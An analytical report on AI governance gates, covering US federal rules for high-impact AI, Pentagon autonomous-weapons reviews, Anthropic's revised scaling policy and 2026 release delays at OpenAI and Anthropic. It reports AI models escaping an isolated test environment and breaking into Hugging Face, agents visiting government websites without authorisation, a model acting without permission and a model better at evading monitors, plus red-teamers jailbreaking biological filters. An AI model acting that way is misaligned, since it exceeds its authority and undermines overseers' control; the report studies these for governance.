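Outsiders can learn less about compliance from published assessments. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, found that the national police and the agencies responsible for employment, transport and veterans had completed assessments. But a list of completed assessments can't show how many systems should have had one and didn't. It may also omit the gate's best results, because a department that dropped a project after a worrying score would have nothing to launch and might never publish the assessment.

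### The American deadline for high-impact AI

The US government's main gate for civilian AI requires agencies to stop using systems that don't comply, but it does not directly control funding. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, set out the rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things.

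Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document minimum practices for these uses. They must test a system before deploying it, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal against its decisions. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review its impact assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must discontinue it safely.

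The memorandum allows several exceptions:

- An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice by finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, renew it every year and normally publish a summary.
- A pilot is exempt if it is limited in size and length and the chief AI officer has certified it.
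- An agency can decide that a use isn't high-impact after all. For types of use that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, an official must explain this decision in writing.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline and checked their public inventories of AI uses.

| Agency | What FedScoop found |
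|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | It listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | It said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review and unfinished monitoring protocols |
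| State | It retired one use that had been in a pilot; two others had no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | It reclassified two uses as not high-impact and had one waiver in use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | They had posted no updated inventory |

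The deadline led some agencies to act. The Veterans Affairs figures are the most informative because that department had so many systems, though a completed field shows only that someone wrote an answer. NASA's own inventory contradicted part of its general assurance, which is a reason not to rely on such assurances from agencies.

The single waiver doesn't show that agencies complied strictly, because they could also avoid the requirements by reclassifying a use, which for many uses involves less reporting than a waiver. Some reclassifications are probably right. The two at the Energy Department were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, general office tools that may never be the main basis for a decision about anyone. The waiver was odder, because it excused a document-search tool from independent review even though the department didn't class the tool as high-impact.

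The missing agencies matter more than the waiver. Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations. FedScoop describes it as one of the most controversial high-impact uses. Without an updated inventory, the public couldn't tell whether the app met the requirements. Agencies are also responsible for stopping their own non-compliant systems, even when they want to keep them.

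By the time a deadline like this applies to a system already in use, the agency has paid to build it, so stopping saves only the running costs. Most of the benefit of stopping comes from preventing harm, and that benefit doesn't appear in the agency's budget.

### Two reviews for autonomous weapons

On paper, the US Defense Department has a gate for certain autonomous weapons before most of the money is spent. The 2023 version of its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior approval for these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A substantially changed weapon has to go through both reviews again.

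According to the Congressional Research Service, three officials must approve each of the two steps. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both, along with the research under secretary for the first and the acquisition under secretary for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

The directive dates from 2012, but there is little sign that anyone has used the review. In 2019 a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Human Rights Watch, 2023). *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, also concluded that the requirement had apparently never been used. When DefenseScoop asked officials whether they had approved any systems under the revised directive, they repeatedly declined to discuss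 specific weapons (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

An unused gate could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, that the exemptions covered every weapon the department wanted, or that developers avoided designs that would need it. The public record doesn't show which is right, whereas auditors have published a great deal about ordinary weapons programmes. The 2023 revision may at least have made the review easier to use. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it turned a vague process into a clear procedure, with a flowchart and a working group to run it, without adding major new limits.

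### Pilots and computing power inside companies

Companies rarely have to publish why they funded one AI pilot and dropped another, so much of the writing on the subject is advice. In *AI That Actually Ships* (2026), an article published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, Ram Kumar Nimmakayala recommends separating the prototype, pilot and production stages with gates. To pass a gate, a team must show measured value with real users, an approved source of data, a named owner after launch and a rehearsed way to withdraw the system. He also recommends that the team agree, before starting work, on the single number it will use to judge success.

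This advice is sensible, but Nimmakayala offers no data on whether companies that follow it waste less money. One suggested target is for an assistant for support staff to handle 20% to 40% of questions with fewer than 5% unsafe responses. That target needs care because an assistant that answered 10,000 questions a month could meet it while giving nearly 500 unsafe responses. Nimmakayala expects software to flag those responses, so the system's safety would depend on how well the flagging worked.

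The share of pilots that reach production is a poor measure of how well a company runs its gates. In the example at the start, 70% of projects would fail, so a perfect gate would stop 70% of pilots. A company that sent nearly all its pilots to production would score higher on this measure but lose money. To judge the gate, the company would need to know how many of the systems it built succeeded and, ideally, whether the ones it stopped would have failed. It can rarely find out whether the stopped systems would have failed, because it never builds them.

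Frontier developers also have to ration computing power, and whoever allocates it runs a funding gate, even if the company doesn't call it that. Small training runs serve as the pilot and a full-scale run as the build. A team that wants the full-scale run has to persuade someone that its small-scale results will hold at full scale.

A developer that has already bought or rented its chips gets no money back by cancelling a run, but it can use the chips for another project. If that project could earn $9 million, cancelling is worth $9 million. If the chips would sit idle, cancelling saves little more than the cost of electricity. Developers with many promising projects waiting can more easily justify strict gates, while those with spare capacity have a financial reason to let doubtful runs continue.

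A developer can divide a large run further by saving copies of the model as it trains and testing them before deciding whether to allocate more computing time. It can also halt a run partway, as OpenAI has done. But a model that learns faster than expected will look like a better investment to the people who allocate computing power and is also more likely to cross a capability threshold, so the same test result could justify either giving the team more computing power or stopping the run.

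## What did Anthropic's written policy change inside the company?

Outsiders can read an AI company's release rules, but they rarely see how the rules affect its work. The most detailed inside account concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic replaced much of the policy in February 2026, it published an assessment of what had worked and what hadn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is a longer, personal account by Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee.

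When Anthropic and Karnofsky describe harm done by the old policy, they are also arguing for the new one. Anthropic was explaining why it had loosened its promises. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting.

The old policy tied its capability thresholds to increasingly strict safeguards, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs. ASL-3 was mainly for models that might help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. It had a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025 and has kept it in place since. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic was supposed to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards in time.

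### Resistance to jailbreaks

To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers to guard against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The classifiers are programs that screen what users send and what the model writes, and block dangerous content. Karnofsky says the researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

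Engineers then had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same filters. These people had different managers and different views of what was dangerous. The policy gave them a declared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with several departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, only some teams would have treated the problem as important, and the defences would have been weak.

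This is plausible, because one product without a filter can undo the work on all the others. But nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Anthropic notes that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers, so it might have built its own anyway. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result was worth so much effort.

Anthropic's filters do seem to have put it at a commercial disadvantage. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors use this to win customers. A company that wanted only to look compliant would have had good reason to relax them.

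People disagree about how much protection the filters give. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post that about ten hours' work would get almost any model to answer a particular dangerous question. That would hardly inconvenience anyone trying to build a weapon. But Habryka had spent only about five hours on the subject, and his example involved chemical weapons, which the ASL-3 safeguards did not cover at the time. A member of the team behind that example replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, in about 40 person-hours, and had reported the weakness so that it could be fixed. Forty hours might deter a curious amateur, but a determined group would find the time, unless monitoring caught its failed attempts.

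### Security and the safeguards report

The policy's effect on information security was mixed. Karnofsky says it led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, which he considers good. It also led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. At ten megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy one terabyte of weights, which gives the company time to notice.

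Karnofsky thinks these limits on data were a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He considers meeting that stricter standard unrealistic in the time available, and believes the company would probably have met the easier one even without the limits.

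Anthropic settled the question in version 2.2 of its policy by excluding sophisticated insiders. Anthropic dates that version to 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, so the company adopted the easier reading of its rule just as it had to comply with it.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says collecting the information in one place showed the company where its defences were weakest. The report also affected later decisions, because when someone proposed changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, colleagues often pointed out that the next update would have to explain the change.

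As with a recorded waiver, someone had to defend the decision in writing. This may be the easiest to achieve of the benefits Karnofsky describes, because it depends on publishing a report, not on threatening to stop a release. He doesn't say how many proposals staff dropped or changed as a result.

### Pressure on the people assessing the models

The next thresholds covered models that could help expert teams make far worse weapons or could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Staff understood the policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its model weights from government-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation,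 says its own highest security standard is currently impossible to meet.

According to Karnofsky, the urgency staff had felt about ASL-3 disappeared. They could spend heavily on efforts that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

The people assessing the models knew that one possible finding could badly damage the company. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he was close to that work and is not neutral about it.

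Any company that assesses its own models has this problem if a bad result has severe consequences for the company. It can make those consequences milder, or it can let someone outside make the assessment. Anthropic mostly made the consequences milder, and requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky explains that few suitable reviewers exist, partly because Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety nonprofits and may become major donors to them. He also worries that the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer. The conflicts of interest are a real difficulty, but the lack of recourse is a weaker objection because a reviewer whom the company could easily overrule would add little.

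Karnofsky also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose. He presents this mainly as a general risk and gives no clear case of it at Anthropic. His closest example is the security work, where staff put a lot of effort into a few measures associated with ASL-3 and may have neglected broader improvements.

Habryka says Anthropic could have known that it couldn't meet the higher targets. He had repeatedly told its employees that no company could withstand state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and they had dismissed the warning. Karnofsky admits that when he first promoted these policies, he expected companies to object to requirements they couldn't meet, but Anthropic apparently didn't object strongly enough.

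### The zone of ambiguity

A capability threshold is useful only if testers can tell whether a model has crossed it, and for biology, Anthropic found that they often couldn't. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But a model's good answers to biology questions don't prove that a novice could use them to make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic calls this uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity".

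Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not show that the risk was low. It also supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence. More than nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials like this one take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Even a fairly large trial can fail to show whether a model helps. Suppose 12 of 75 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, compared with 6 of 75 without it. The success rate has doubled from 8% to 16%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +18 percentage points, so the model might make no difference or might more than triple the success rate.

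Anthropic added safeguards despite the ambiguity because they were a manageable precaution. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and evidence this uncertain persuaded few people. A pause would have been far more disruptive than filters, and Karnofsky thought that pausing on such evidence would look like crying wolf. The old policy used the same threshold to trigger both safeguards and a pause, although a pause calls for much stronger evidence.

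The evidence has since become more worrying. In September, McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose activity could support weapons development. The following month, Amodei wrote that trials of how much models help with biology had produced concerning results. The blocked accounts suggest that some people may be trying to misuse the models, but they don't show how much the models would have helped.

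### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Anthropic blames a combination of ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky's main argument is that some competitors are close enough behind Anthropic to treat a pause there as an opportunity. He also thinks the leader in a race can propose a truce more credibly than a company that has fallen back. He doesn't rule out pausing alone, but he doubts he could turn the circumstances that might justify it into a reliable rule. He has a document on those circumstances, but outsiders can't hold the company to it while it stays private.

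The commitment had always included an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how it widened. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

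Before the 2026 revision of its policy, Anthropic began with strong requirements for future models and could lower them if competitors did less. It now begins with weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The company says it will grade its progress towards these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

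Williams and Freund also point out a less noticed change. The new policy drops the old threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. At that threshold, the company had promised to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Its removal could matter sooner than the loss of ASL-5, because a model would probably be able to replace a junior researcher before it could double the pace of AI progress.

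### The critics and the replies

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. He considers the revision a broken promise, though he adds that Karnofsky himself had been consistent. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the old policy did state when the company would pause, and that whether the policy could later change was a separate matter. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to something if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky responds to that objection by saying that this revision took a year of hard work, so Anthropic can't in practice rewrite the policy whenever it likes.

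The wording of the old policy supports Anthropic's position, but its employees seem to have described a stronger commitment. Williams and Freund conclude that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. They disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that admitting the change is better than silently breaking the commitment later. In a second post, thezvi objects that Anthropic now promises to make good arguments but is also the judge of whether they are good.

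Critics also worry about the effect on other companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which then gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

The Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Signatories include two Nobel laureates, the head of PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent supporter of faster AI development. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA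 segura'* (2026), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, argues that a company cannot convincingly call itself safe while weakening its earlier commitments.

The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, which the company announced and explained at length. The broader claim that Anthropic is unsafe needs other evidence. As Exame notes, the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

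Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Amodei had already answered similar criticism in October, when he defended the revision as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money, including the strict biological filters and a delay of several months in the general release of its Mythos models.

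On 30 November, when Amodei announced a six-week delay in training the next model, he called for laws to block models that pass certain thresholds without better safety and security (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had stopped imposing roughly the same rule on itself. His call is consistent with the company's argument that such a rule works only if everyone has to follow it, but no developer has to follow it until a law passes.

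Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that from the start the policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The benefits Karnofsky describes mostly concern weapons and the theft of models, so they don't address this criticism.

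### Would Anthropic have met its new targets anyway?

Karnofsky concludes that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. To choose goals for the new roadmap, staff asked who would need to help with each one and whether those people thought it was doable.

The same method could also produce a list of things teams already planned to do. Anthropic would then meet most of its goals with little disruption, and some goals would be close to its existing practice. If the goals were changing what people did, there should be signs of disruption, such as staff moved from other work or a product delayed to meet a goal's deadline. Anthropic's roadmap updates and *Previous goals* allow a partial check.

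| Goal | Original target | What happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start unusually ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic started two |
| Report on how its policies for keeping customer data affect safety | 1 April 2026 | Staff finished on 29 March; Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
| List what a highly secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, then reported that it had broadly finished |
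| Build a prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Anthropic built it |
| Check more systematically that Claude's training matches its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic did much of the work, tested its safety arguments less than intended and retired the goal |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Staff finished on 6 October |

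Some of these results suggest that Anthropic was already heading in that direction. When it set the constitution goal, the company said its practices were "already fairly similar" to what it promised. It tried reviewing samples of training data but stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. Anthropic also began a major project on customer data but decided against a new public goal, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

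The jailbreak goal is better evidence for Karnofsky's view. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it, and chose in advance to compare its work with that of outside testers. Its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two, while people had taken weeks or months. Still, Anthropic judged the result itself, and finishing almost three months early could mean either that the target motivated staff or that it was too easy.

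The delayed security project is harder to interpret. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to put more resources into another security goal on the roadmap. The company evidently used the roadmap to choose between two safety projects, but none of the published updates describes it delaying a product to meet a roadmap goal.

A better test would compare the goals with the plans and budgets that teams had before the roadmap existed. Employees can read an unredacted version of the roadmap and may know the answer, but the public record doesn't include those earlier plans.

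Karnofsky's most convincing success, jailbreak resistance, also came from the old policy. Anthropic chose that target because it thought meeting it would keep the risk low, not because it looked achievable, and staff didn't know they could meet it until they tried. The policy at the time also said that Anthropic would pause if it failed. Karnofsky thinks people acted mainly because everyone knew that the leadership had declared a goal, and less because of the threatened pause. He may be right, but Anthropic has removed the threat and has yet to show that a public goal alone can get as many departments to accept a comparable burden.

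## Have written thresholds stopped or delayed releases?

A published threshold has clearly delayed a release at least once. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its Astra model because the model might have reached a level of hacking ability the company had defined in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training or releases several other times that year, but attributed those delays to an accident, a disappointing test or weak safeguards, not to a published capability threshold.

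| When (2026) | What the company held back | Reason it gave | Did it cite a published capability threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of its Mythos models | Cyber safeguards were too weak | No |
| After an incident in July | OpenAI: some training, for two weeks | Its models had broken into Hugging Face | No |
| Summer | Anthropic: some training, for several weeks | Two incidents during tests | No |
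| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6 Astra and some work on it | It could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Yes |
| Late September | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions | No |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | No |
| Autumn | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were below standard | No |
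| November to January | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model | It wanted to meet a higher safety standard | No |

These are only the delays that the companies chose to announce, sometimes after they had ended. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). That pause lasted several weeks, so it had probably begun before Anthropic compared itself with OpenAI.

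### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was already tightening its security when Astra's test results came in. In July, models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed each kind of work once it had better controls. For two weeks, it also paused its newest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

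On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI had set this threshold long before it tested Astra.

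Some effects of the threshold can be separated from those of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI required the new monitoring for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only when reinforcement learning or tests involved tools. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, citing the model's possible Critical rating. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

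The two-week training pause seems to have had a different cause. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and that it used the time to secure its training systems. OpenAI gives no exact dates, but if the pause began on 21 July, it ended on 4 August, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra.

Press coverage made it easy to credit the threshold with the pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development of a Critical model. OpenAI added to the confusion by telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its statement that day listed the Hugging Face incident first among its reasons.

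The framework's strictest rule, that OpenAI must halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, was never really tested, because OpenAI never publicly rated Astra Critical while it still considered the safeguards inadequate. Throughout August, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical. Smaller training runs continued under tighter controls, and on 28 August the company restarted its largest run, which was for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it announced in the same statement that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

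This order of events meant that OpenAI had already chosen and approved its safeguards by the time the strictest rule applied. In the company's defense, acting on a suspicion is more cautious than waiting for proof, and a thorough assessment takes weeks.

The rating itself took judgement. Astra scored 100% on a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI worried that the training data contained the answers, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws and had experts try the model against well-protected software. Even with good results from these tests, someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

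The threshold determined when Astra needed stronger safeguards, but not how strong they had to be. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, without the usual safeguards. Sol tried to access off-limits systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI announced them without a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have delayed the launch further.

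OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The company disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than Sol at evading OpenAI's monitors when instructed to try. It noted that the tests were artificial and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. OpenAI's published rules don't explain how to weigh better behaviour against weaker monitoring, so the company had to use its judgement here too.

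The work on Astra added a new gate, a blocking evaluation of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) that OpenAI now runs before employees may use the model. The Hugging Face incident happened during the company's own testing, so a gate at the public launch would not have prevented it.

The 7 August decision could have delayed Astra's release by at most 27 days, and probably by less, because a model still in testing would not have launched the next day. OpenAI had not announced a release date to compare with. It says the tighter security caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot.

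OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a source says the Hugging Face incident started a wider change in how AI companies think about scaling safely. Members of Congress were calling for new measures, and a press report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) discusses one bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, alongside Astra.

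OpenAI might therefore have delayed Astra even without a threshold. But although Astra had not attacked anyone, the company announced within a day that the model might be too dangerous to develop as planned. It also voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A named, publicly defined threshold made the announcement much easier to write, and harder to avoid once staff had reached their conclusion.

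### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI decided not to release its successor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

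OpenAI did not attribute the decision to a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model can overstep a user's instructions without becoming more capable in any of the framework's three categories, so a company that checked only its published capability thresholds could have released this model.

OpenAI may still have had a written threshold internally, such as a minimum score for staying within scope, that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. Or senior staff may have looked at the results and disliked them. Outsiders can't tell which happened. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what its criteria meant, and called for independent oversight (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision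 to withholding a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, but Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within scope. OpenAI treated these as separate criteria in its decision and did not let the gain in persistence offset the loss in staying within scope.

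Holding the model back probably did OpenAI little commercial harm, because it had other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and it had others on the way (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). The timing was awkward, though, since OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day.

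News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled the model or delayed it. OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model, so some of the work may reach customers in a later version.

Recent events also pushed OpenAI towards caution. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by visiting government websites without authorisation. According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement. But political pressure was mixed, as Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

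### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei published an essay on what AI legislation should contain and what Anthropic had already done voluntarily, including postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, so the decision came long before any release gate.

Amodei's own post on X links the six weeks to pretraining, but some reports, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), describe them as a delay to a release. The confusion is understandable because the essay also covers two other delays, which Johnson quotes. Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse, and it had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened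 monitoring.

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had raised the safety and security standards required for training its next generation of models and needed time to meet them, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. According to Amodei, no security incident prompted the delay. This resembles a gate, with a standard and a consequence for missing it. But Amodei calls the company's voluntary actions first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time", which suggests that the standard was not yet a settled rule. Anthropic also raised the standards shortly before applying them, whereas OpenAI had published its Critical threshold long before testing Astra.

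The delay caused a kind of disruption that does not appear in the updates to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

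Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial", because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead in a six-week delay. METR also estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that pace, six weeks of progress equals about 12 weeks at the earlier rate.

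These figures probably overstate the loss. Only pretraining of the next model stopped, and Anthropic had continued to update its existing Mythos and Fable models in recent months (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have considered the delay ruinous, though one day's trading is weak evidence, especially 11 days after a company goes public.

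Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had given two reasons for slowing down. Amodei argued that AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable group of agents, behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident, could do catastrophic damage. Neither reason was a threshold, but he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

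By late November, Anthropic also had political reasons. Voters had shown hostility to AI in the midterms, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had promised to make AI regulation a priority for a Democratic majority. The Center for AI Safety had called Anthropic unsafe in a statement published 12 days before the essay.

Caution can also help with recruitment. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. If he is right, a delay also brings Anthropic some benefit.

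Anthropic has said less about what would end the delay. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not announced how it will measure that progress. Amodei makes a similar promise about AI development as a whole, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover this.

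Under another new measure, which is easier to check, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Staff could still argue about which models advance the frontier, but anyone with access to the records could count the days. Anthropic describes the waiting period as experimental, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for a possible law, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

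### Does a company need a binding rule?

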